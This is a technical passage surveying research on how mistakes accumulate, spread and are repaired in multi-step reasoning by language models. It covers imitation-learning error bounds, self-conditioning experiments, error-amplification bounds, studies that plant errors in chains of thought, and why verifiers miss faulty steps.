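An earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell limits the damage. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and the task has $T$ steps, each of which costs 1 if it goes wrong. In the worst case the learner never recovers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the $T-t+1$ steps from there to the end, so the expected cost is

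$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

The expected number of wrong steps can grow with $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the task, because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it that can go wrong. If the chance of a first mistake at each step is $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and every later step is also wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.53 in a task of 10 steps and 1.97 in a task of 20.

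If the only reward comes at the end, an early mistake costs no more than a late one. The probability of failure is then at most the probability of making any mistake:

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon.$$

This is the bound that applies to training on outcome rewards, and it grows only in proportion to $T$. The quadratic bound applies to the number of wrong steps. In an example from sequence prediction cited by Ross and colleagues, a predictor that errs 1 per cent of the time when given the correct previous output makes, by their formula, about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it has to use its own outputs.

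Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The extra cost is then roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course in a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows linearly with $T$. If the expert can't recover from the mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and DAgger loses its advantage. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that act over many turns.

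An expert can usually recover from a mistake in a written solution right away. If the solution wrongly says "The new price is 90 dollars", a competent writer can correct the figure in one sentence. But a model that has learned only from clean solutions has seen few such corrections. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on prefixes it wrote itself, including those with mistakes, so we can't simply apply the imitation bounds to models trained on rewards.

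### Does longer have to mean worse?

Even for pure imitation, the quadratic bound turned out to be too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss for next-token prediction. It penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that the learner's shortfall in expected reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

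$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the range of the total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner could choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear.

This requires that $\Pi$ contain the expert's policy and that neither $R$ nor $|\Pi|$ grow with length. An outcome reward keeps $R$ at 1, and a transformer uses the same weights at every position, which helps keep $|\Pi|$ from growing.

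The result is compatible with $p^t$. In the older argument, the error rate per step stays fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. Their proof bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a complete run. If that chance stays the same as runs get longer, the error rate per step must fall. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with length. In a simplified test of language generation, it was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut.

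In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that the learner be able to represent the expert exactly, which a small model trained on a large one's text probably cannot. Even if the best available policy is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the target in squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, next-token prediction may select one whose distance grows like $\varepsilon^2 T$. They proved that any objective that adds up a loss token by token has this weakness in the worst case. Methods that avoid it exist, but they are computationally impractical.

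Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a learner capable in principle of matching the expert but trained on noisy demonstrations. If a random action replaces the expert's with probability $\eta$ at each step, only a fraction $(1-\eta)^T$ of $T$-step demonstrations stay uncorrupted. To match the clean expert, the learner may need a number of demonstrations that grows like $1/(1-\eta)^T$, a factor that exceeds 20,000 with 1 per cent noise and 1,000 steps. On-policy distillation avoids this exponential growth. The student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own choice of token at each point, so the student gets feedback on the states it reaches. In tests on modular addition and school-level word problems, on-policy distillation clearly beat behaviour cloning when the teacher was noisy.

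These are worst-case theorems about learning from a teacher. To find out whether a trained language model makes more mistakes after an earlier one, researchers have to insert mistakes into its reasoning and count how many follow.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs almost no intelligence. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −5, the correct replies are 12 and then 7. The prompt supplies the plan and all the facts, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

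The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to reply without written reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of making no mistakes by turn 15. Under the simple formula, that implies an accuracy of at most 95.5 per cent per turn, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect start. When the researchers scored turns individually, they found that accuracy fell as the conversation went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A carried error (a false result that follows correctly from an earlier false one) therefore did not count as a new mistake.

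The decline could have come from the growing length of the input or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with replies containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. If the history is completely correct, length must explain any drop since turn 1. If accuracy falls further as the proportion of errors rises, the errors must be responsible, because the length hasn't changed. The researchers found both effects and call the second one *self-conditioning*, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own mistakes.

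One mistake may lead to more because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what it already contains. This ability is useful when a prompt includes a few worked examples, which improve the model's answers. But a history full of wrong totals also acts as a set of examples, and can lead the model to produce more wrong totals.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But size did not remove self-conditioning, and all three became less accurate as the researchers added errors to the history.

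Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier replies were all right or all wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference: reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation, and the experiment deleted their reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers also noticed that the thinking models did not refer back to their previous answers.

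A model that ignores its earlier answers isn't affected by the errors in them, but this doesn't show that it can reason well from a prefix it relies on. The experiment also planted errors in finished replies, so it doesn't cover cases like the coat problem, where the sentence about 90 dollars would be part of the chain of thought the model is still writing.

Other remedies had mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only if the task no longer depends on anything in the older turns. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing helped Gemma3 models at first, but they then ran out of context sooner. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved with this instruction and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

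To find evidence from less artificial tasks, the researchers read annotated failures on three benchmarks for agents. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are rough because they come from reading notes about agents that repeated earlier mistakes, and the researchers did not vary the history to test whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

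Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy. With thinking, GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's score corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested could complete more than six. These scores date from 2025, and several generations of models have followed. The six-step limit is unlikely to hold for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can solve competition problems without written reasoning.

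More recent models still make more errors when they build on their own wrong answers, though the effect can be modest. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions that need four linked answers. One question requires the author of the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), his country (Ireland), the number of three-person committees that seven people can form (35) and the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael). When models answered directly and carried their own earlier answers forward, they got the last step wrong 33.0 per cent of the time. Supplying the correct earlier answers lowered that error rate by 4.7 points, so most errors at the last step came from the difficulty of the step itself rather than from earlier mistakes.

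### When errors shrink and when they grow

An error can also change size as it passes through later steps. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe this with a formula from control theory:

$$e_{t+1} = J_t e_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is the error after step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is the new error that the step adds, and $J_t$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly the step's output responds to small changes in its input. Old errors fade if each Jacobian shrinks every error it acts on, but errors can grow exponentially if the Jacobians stretch them. Cai and colleagues present this as an analytical aid, because one generally can't differentiate a reasoning state.

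The price of the coat is a number, so the formula applies to it literally. A fall of 25 per cent multiplies the price by 0.75. If the model writes 90 dollars instead of 100 after the rise, its error of 10 dollars shrinks to 7.50 after the fall. But the final answer, 12.50, is still wrong and gets no reward. A shrinking error helps only if the grader accepts answers that are close or the error eventually becomes too small to matter.

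Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, turned the idea into a bound that they could compute for language models. Let $\|J_i^{(t)}\|$ be the greatest factor by which step $t$ can stretch a small error in step $i$. They define the amplification from step $i$ to step $t$ as

$$\rho_i^{(t)} = \|J_i^{(t)}\| + \sum_{k=i+1}^{t-1} \|J_k^{(t)}\|\,\rho_i^{(k)},$$

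using the largest value of each norm over all inputs. The first term is the direct effect of step $i$ on step $t$. The sum adds the indirect effects, in which the error first alters a step $k$ in between. Written out in full, $\rho_i^{(t)}$ multiplies the sensitivities along each route from $i$ to $t$ and adds up the routes. The bound is

$$|L - L^*| \le C_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \rho_t^{(T)}\varepsilon_t + \text{a second-order term},$$

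where $L$ is the loss at the final step when the model continues from its own steps, $L^*$ the loss when it continues from correct ones, $\varepsilon_t$ the largest error at step $t$ given correct earlier steps, and $C_1$ a limit on how fast the loss can change. The second-order term depends on the squares of the accumulated errors.

The number of routes matters because a step in a text can draw on every earlier step. Suppose all the sensitivities are 0.5. An error would shrink to about a thousandth of its size in ten steps if each step depended only on the one before it. If each step depends on all the earlier ones, the amplification over those ten steps is $0.5 \times 1.5^9$, or about 19. A chain of individually stable steps can therefore be unstable, at least in the worst case.

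To take derivatives of text, Li and colleagues worked with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, and treated the output as a weighted average over possible next tokens. In real generation, the model selects a single token, so a small disturbance often leaves the choice unchanged but occasionally changes "100" to "90".

The evidence comes from fine-tuning Qwen-1.5B, Llama-1B and Gemma-2B to carry out graph algorithms on ten-node networks. In the plotted tests, which had at most six steps, the bound and the actual gap in loss both rose steeply. For Qwen on one of these tasks, the bound was 6 to 9 times the gap. At five steps, it was about 150,000 times the gap for Gemma and 2.3 million times for Llama. A bound that loose can't predict how much damage a mistake will do, but for both Gemma and Llama, ranking three training methods by the bound gave the same order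 as ranking them by the measured gap.

Li and colleagues also trained models with coarsely rounded weights, which reduces the sensitivities but makes individual steps less accurate. With one-bit weights on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, total amplification fell from 34.4 to 9.3 and accuracy rose from 73.1 to 76.2 per cent, despite larger errors at individual steps. On Bellman-Ford, another shortest-path algorithm, amplification fell only from 177 to 144 and accuracy dropped from 75.3 to 69.6 per cent. So coarse rounding improves accuracy only when the reduction in amplification outweighs the added errors. All of these models learned from worked solutions, and nobody has yet measured whether reinforcement learning reduces the sensitivities.

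### Where failures begin

If every step carried the same risk, first mistakes would be spread fairly evenly through a solution. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for first mistakes in one model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter member of the DeepSeek-R1 family. They split each solution at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro label every segment as valid or invalid, with human checks. A failure onset is an invalid segment that immediately follows a valid one.

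More than 85 per cent of errors began in the first 30 per cent of the text, and 43.5 per cent of failed solutions contained exactly one invalid segment. After the error began, the model typically continued at length with segments that were plausible given that error.

A constant error rate doesn't produce this pattern if solutions have a fixed length and errors are irreparable. If a fraction $q$ of solutions succeed, the share of first errors in the first 30 per cent of the text should be

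$$\frac{1-q^{0.3}}{1-q}.$$

The model solved between 13 and 57 per cent of the problems in the three competition sets that Zhu and colleagues report, which implies a share between 36 and 52 per cent. A share of 85 per cent would require a success rate of about 0.2 per cent.

However, early first mistakes don't prove that early steps are riskier, because failed solutions were also much longer than correct ones. Suppose a correct solution takes 20 segments and a failed one runs to 70. Any mistake in the first 20 segments then falls in the first 29 per cent of the failed solution, even if each of those segments was equally risky. Differences in difficulty also make mistakes more concentrated near the start, since solutions to hard problems tend to go wrong soon, and those that remain free of mistakes are mostly for easier problems. The early first mistakes rule out a constant mistake rate over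 the whole text, but not a constant rate up to the first mistake.

Zhu and colleagues labelled a segment invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the model from reaching the correct answer. After one mistake has already done so, it is hard to say whether a later one "prevents" anything, and a segment that merely builds on the first mistake introduces no new error. This definition therefore tends to produce a low count of invalid segments, so the 43.5 per cent is only weak evidence against self-conditioning.

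The model also tended to be less certain at an onset. Entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, rose sharply there and stayed higher on average in invalid segments. This suggests that many mistakes were close choices. To test whether another choice would have worked, the researchers returned to the last valid segment and sampled new continuations. This avoids the mistake, which is easier than repairing it. In more than 20 per cent of failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. In the others none did, so the value of the prefix was probably already low before the first visible error.

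Zhu and colleagues used these findings to build a method called GUARD. At the start of a new segment, it checks whether the entropy is above the 90th percentile for the text so far. If so, it tries three 200-token continuations: the model's default, one that begins with "Wait," and one that begins with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. When less than a fifth of the token budget remains, it also ends the reasoning as soon as the model writes "Wait".

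GUARD raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks from 36.2 to 45.0 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 51.3 to 59.8 for one with 7 billion and from 61.8 to 71.3 for one with 32 billion. Without the rule that ends late reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 53.0 per cent, 1.7 points above its score without GUARD. Branching at uncertain moments therefore accounts for little of the gain by itself, and much of the gain depends on stopping the model from using its remaining tokens on a solution that has probably already failed.

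## When does a model recover from a mistake?

The formula $p^t$ treats a wrong step as final. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. They call a prefix good if the model's current line of reasoning has no unresolved error, and bad otherwise. Each new step turns a good prefix bad with probability $a$ and repairs a bad one with probability $b$.

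In the coat problem, "The new price is 90 dollars" breaks the prefix, and a later correction to 100 dollars repairs it. So a good prefix can contain false statements, as long as the model no longer relies on them.

### Breaking and repairing

Let $g_t$ be the probability that the prefix is good after $t$ steps. It is good if it was good before and the latest step did not break it, or if it was bad and the latest step repaired it:

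$$g_t = (1-a)\,g_{t-1} + b\,(1-g_{t-1}) = b + (1-a-b)\,g_{t-1}.$$

With constant rates, $g_t$ settles at the value that the recursion leaves unchanged. Setting $g_t = g_{t-1} = g^*$ gives

$$g^* = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Each step multiplies the distance from $g^*$ by $1-a-b$. Since a solution starts out good ($g_0 = 1$),

$$g_t = \frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}\,(1-a-b)^t.$$

When $b = 0$, this reduces to the old formula, $(1-a)^t$. The table shows the percentage of prefixes that are good if each step breaks a good prefix with probability $a = 0.02$.

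| Repair rate $b$ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 83 | 51 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 88 | 83 | 83 |

These rates are only illustrative, but they show how much repair matters. With any fixed repair rate above zero, the chance of success eventually stops falling as the solution gets longer. (A fixed rate also implies that an error made 50 steps ago is as easy to repair as a new one, which is doubtful.)

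Gan and colleagues let both probabilities vary from step to step. They train a process reward model, built on Qwen3-4B, to estimate a break and a repair probability for every step of a solution. The recursion combines these estimates into $g_t$, the score of the prefix after step $t$. Some of the training solutions have human labels on individual steps, from the PRM800K dataset. Those labels contain little information about repair because the annotators stopped at the first error. For three times as many solutions, training uses only whether the final answer is correct. The final score depends on all the earlier estimates, so training on this one label can adjust any of them. If the model estimates a high break probability at step 3 but the answer is correct, training pushes it to raise the repair probability at a later step or lower the break probability at step 3.

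Beam search guided by the scores chose better between partial solutions, averaging 71.9 per cent accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, against 66.3 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established process reward model. In reinforcement learning, Gan and colleagues used the scores only when all eight sampled answers to a problem were wrong, a case in which GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 65.4 per cent, compared with 63.0 for GRPO alone. It fell to 63.2 when they fixed the repair probability at zero, so almost all of the gain depended on modelling repair.

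However, the trained estimates don't show how often models recover. The factor $1-a-b$, which is 0.88 in the last row of the table, has a median of only 0.09 in the trained model. At that value, the score from two steps earlier has almost no influence on the current one. This suggests that the model scores each prefix mostly independently of its earlier scores. To measure recovery directly, researchers plant errors in solutions and see what the model does next.

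### Bypass, correction and propagation

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, start from questions that a model has answered correctly in at least three steps. They alter one step, delete everything after it and make the model continue. They then sort the continuations into three classes:

- *Silent bypass*: the model ignores the false step and carries on correctly.
- *Self-correction*: the model points out the error and fixes it.
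- *Error propagation*: the model follows the false step to a wrong answer.

Gan and colleagues count both bypass and self-correction as repairs, because the error no longer affects the reasoning. The table gives percentages for Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, over 21,238 continuations.

| Task | Accuracy without planted errors | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
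| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Propagation rises as the tasks get harder for the model. But Jia and Mu had altered numbers and operations in the school problems, and inserted false verbal claims in the other two sets, such as a confident statement that a wrong option is correct. The kind of error could therefore explain the difference. To separate the two factors, they tried both kinds of error on school problems and on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. These are the percentages that propagated:

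| | School mathematics | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False verbal claim | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Both kinds of error propagated more as difficulty increased. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8 per cent. But the kind of error can matter more than this comparison suggests. On hard arithmetic, an altered number propagated more than three times as often as a false claim, presumably because the calculation uses the number directly. The size of the alteration hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as more than doubling it.

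The distinction between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. A language model labelled the continuations, and when Jia and Mu tried four versions of its instructions, the share of continuations without propagation that it labelled as bypass ranged from 4 to 89 per cent. Two human annotators, who nearly always agreed with each other, often chose bypass for continuations originally labelled as self-correction, so the self-correction figures are probably too high. The same problem affects the hidden self-correction that Phan and colleagues reported, where a model reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

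The propagation figures are more reliable, but the one for BIG-Bench Hard is probably also too high. In a random sample, the annotators found propagation in 0, 15 and 24 per cent of cases on the three tasks, whereas the automatic labels gave 44 per cent for BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest task. Most of that gap came from correct answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. The tasks rank in the same order under both sets of labels.

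Training on long reasoning seems to help models recover from mistakes, independently of their accuracy. Jia and Mu also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It was less accurate than Gemma on all three tasks but propagated only 5.1, 2.7 and 16.8 per cent of the errors. Those errors were in the solution the model writes after it finishes thinking, so the result may not apply to mistakes in the thinking itself.

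### Interrupting a chain of thought

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did interfere with the thinking. They took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models and made seven kinds of change at five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times. The researchers counted a recovery if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

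Most models recovered almost every time on mathematics, science and logic problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest models were still more than 99 per cent accurate after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the chain than on the one that had started it. QwQ-32B recovered in 97 to 98 per cent of cases when it continued altered chains from weaker models, while the smallest model recovered in 67 per cent when it continued those from QwQ-32B.

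Recovery also makes the reasoning longer. The middle column gives the median change in length across the nine models, calculated from von Recum and colleagues' figures. The last column gives the percentage-point improvement in recovery on logic problems when they added "Wait" straight after a change made 10 per cent of the way through the reasoning.

| Change to the chain | Change in length (%) | Gain from "Wait" (points) |
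|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6 | 0.6 |
| Paraphrase of the chain so far | −37 | 3.0 |
| Random characters | +18 | 2.2 |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158 | 3.2 |
| Wrong step | +16 | 0.9 |
| Invented mathematical fact | +20 | 1.1 |
| Opening of an unrelated chain | +35 | 20.5 |

Inserting a wrong step lengthened most models' reasoning only a little, far less than inserting an irrelevant paragraph did. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose reasoning became about five times as long even when the inserted step was correct.

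von Recum and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". In undisturbed chains, about 15 per cent of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after most interventions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed many of these phrases, the models continued in the same assured style, and doubt fell to about 8 per cent. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it preserved the meaning.

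This is suggestive, but a paraphrase changes more than the amount of doubt, and doubt was only slightly more common in chains that recovered. Adding "Wait" is a more direct test. It helped a lot when the model had gone off topic, but only by about one point after a wrong step. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, which left little room for improvement.

### Early errors do more harm

Changes near the start of a chain did the most damage in this experiment, and Jia and Mu found the same. In their tests, 33.5 per cent of errors a quarter of the way through the chain propagated, compared with 22.5 per cent of errors three quarters of the way through.

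Propagation rose from 19.7 per cent when one or two steps remained to 41.0 per cent when nine or more did. If the repair rate were constant, it would have fallen, because an early error leaves more steps in which to repair it. Part of the rise may occur because long solutions tend to belong to hard problems, and because a late error comes after most of the correct work is done. But the brief burst of doubt suggests another reason: a model usually repairs an error soon or not at all. Once several steps use the 90-dollar price, the text contains several statements that agree with it.

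### Planted errors and a model's own

A planted error may be easier for a model to notice than one it makes itself. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by another model, models still expressed slightly more doubt. In one example, the model wrote "Wait", checked the step and found it correct. So models react partly to unfamiliar text, even when it is correct. A model's own mistake is usually a step to which it assigned a high probability, and if the mistake comes from a misunderstanding, the same misunderstanding can affect its check of that step.

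In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, to test whether it matters who appears to have made the error. Fourteen models without reasoning training were, on average, 64.5 per cent less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Adding "Wait" to that reply removed most of the gap, so the models could often have corrected the error but didn't try.

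He also collected errors that models had really made and left uncorrected. When he presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Authorship therefore explains only a small part of why models miss their own errors. They may miss the rest because they lack the knowledge to recognize them.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), Theron had four ordinary models solve mathematics problems and state, after each step, how confident they were that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step. There were 2,017 solutions with an error on problems that the model solved between 15 and 85 per cent of the time. The models' average confidence at the wrong step ranged from 95 to 99.9 per cent, and it seldom dropped. Only 231 of these solutions (11 per cent) ended in the right answer, and in some of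 those the errors may just have cancelled out.

Theron next cut solutions off after the wrong step, changed the stated confidence and let the models continue. He did the same with solutions that were correct so far. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | After an error, 95% confidence | After an error, 10% confidence | Told that the step is wrong | After sound steps, 95% confidence | After sound steps, 10% confidence |
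|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

A low number is enough to make these models reconsider, so Theron concludes that the obstacle is detecting errors rather than repairing them. The middle column doesn't fully support this, because every model reached the right answer less than half the time even when the prompt named the faulty step.

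Doubt also damages sound reasoning. Suppose a separate checker inserts a low confidence score whenever it suspects an error, and a fraction $\pi$ of its warnings are justified. If a justified warning raises the success rate by $\Delta_e$ and a false alarm lowers it by $\Delta_c$, the warnings help on average only when

$$\pi > \frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_e + \Delta_c}.$$

For Llama, $\Delta_e$ is 10.2 points and $\Delta_c$ is 13.0, so at least 56 per cent of the warnings must be right. The thresholds for the other models range from 36 to 67 per cent.

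Reasoning models recover from their own errors more often than ordinary models do, but not at the rates seen with planted errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that need step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. On one set of visual puzzles, they still recovered from only 23 per cent of those failures. On LogiQA2, a logic test where recognising patterns helps, ordinary models recovered more often.

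In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning chains at 75 per cent of their length and had the model generate the rest again. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, on a 2025 competition. When the original answer was wrong, the model repeated it 61.7 per cent of the time, so it recovered at most 38.3 per cent of the time. When the original answer was correct, the model repeated it 95.5 per cent of the time.

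### Practising recovery

Practice correcting planted errors may not help a model correct its own if the two kinds of error differ. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested this with small multiplication problems and Sudoku. Even training on a wide range of plausible errors did not teach models to correct their own.

Reinforcement learning has had more success. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) trained one model in two roles. In one role it rewrote a passage of a correct solution to make it fail, and in the other it had to reach the right answer anyway. At first it almost never recovered, whereas von Recum and colleagues saw near-perfect recovery. The recovery rate therefore depends heavily on the source of the error and how it was chosen.

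To make successful repairs more common, the researchers showed the model the correct and corrupted passages side by side and asked it to write a repair. They then trained it to produce that repair when it saw only the corrupted passage. After the full training, models also became better at revising their own wrong solutions.

Another method has models practise continuing from the beginnings of their own wrong answers. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that this improves recovery from early mistakes. The gains from teaching correction can be small, however. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a training stage for detecting and fixing errors raised the average accuracy of each of seven models by 0.1 to 2.3 points, after they had already had step-level training.

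### When models check their work

Reasoning models do much of their checking before they have an answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to map which earlier steps each step draws on in 1,260 reasoning texts by five models. Reasoning models averaged 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per text and 6.1 checks of final answers. The paper cites earlier research which found that checks of final answers usually just repeat the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

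The local checks were more productive. Of the statements that a model explicitly corrected, 64 per cent were already right before the correction and 84 per cent were right after it. Expressed doubt was also informative, since 78.1 per cent of the steps that a model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 45.6 per cent of those it commented on unfavourably.

Lee and colleagues also traced whether errors affected the final answer. In reasoning models, 79.6 per cent of errors had no connection to it, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0 per cent contributed to a correct answer, and 14.4 per cent led to a wrong one. The first figure may be too high because the automatic mapping missed or misjudged many links between steps, and a single missing link can make an error look unused.

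### Why the highest recovery rates flatter

A model is most likely to recover when the problem is easy for it, the error looks unlike its own writing, and the error comes late. Training on reasoning that includes checks and corrections also helps. The experiments with planted errors create several of these conditions by design. Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, which removed about a third, and von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved. This makes it easier to attribute a later failure to the intervention, but it excludes the problems on which models make most of their own mistakes.

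Suppose a model tries 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It makes 10 errors on the easy problems and recovers from 95 per cent of them. It makes 60 errors on the hard problems and recovers from 20 per cent of them. Planting errors only in problems that the model can solve would suggest a recovery rate of about 95 per cent. But the model recovers from only about 31 per cent of the 70 errors it actually makes.

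## Why are mistakes in intermediate steps hard to notice?

A model has to detect a mistake before it can deliberately correct it, but the models in Theron's experiment usually stayed confident when they made mistakes. Human experts and *verifiers* (models that check other models' work) also overlook faulty steps.

### A false step can read like a true one

One example comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*. The problem asks for a whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 such that $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. A small Qwen model correctly subtracts 360 to get $\cos 208^\circ$, then uses the rule

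$$\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta).$$

This rule holds for sines, but for cosines the right-hand side needs a minus sign. The model goes on to $\cos 28^\circ$, although the correct $n$ is 152. The false rule is stated as briefly and confidently as the true statement before it, and it differs from a correct identity by only one symbol. A reader who doesn't remember the identity has to test the rule. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, tested the rule with $\theta = 30^\circ$ and found that the two sides had opposite signs.

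Verifiers often skip such tests. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that simplifies $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ to $x + 44$ instead of $x + 59$. Qwen3-8B, acting as the verifier, repeated the faulty working and accepted it.

### The fault may be an omission

Suppose a model has to solve

$$(x-2)(x+2) = 5(x-2).$$

A model solving $(x-2)(x+2)=5(x-2)$ divides both sides by $x-2$, gets $x+2=5$ and answers $x=3$. The division looks like routine simplification, but it loses the solution $x=2$, which makes both sides of the original equation zero. Dividing by $x-2$ is valid only if $x-2$ isn't zero, and the model never mentions that condition.

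If we replace $x-2$ with $x^2+1$ on both sides, the same step is harmless, because $x^2+1$ is never zero for a real $x$. The two derivations would look almost identical. Substituting the answer back into the equation confirms that 3 is a solution, but can't reveal that another one is missing.

Using a theorem when its hypotheses don't hold is a similar mistake. For example, the intermediate value theorem requires a continuous function. The function $1/(x-0.5)$ is −2 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$, but it has a break at $x=0.5$ and is never zero. A solution that used the theorem to claim a zero between 0 and 1 would be wrong.

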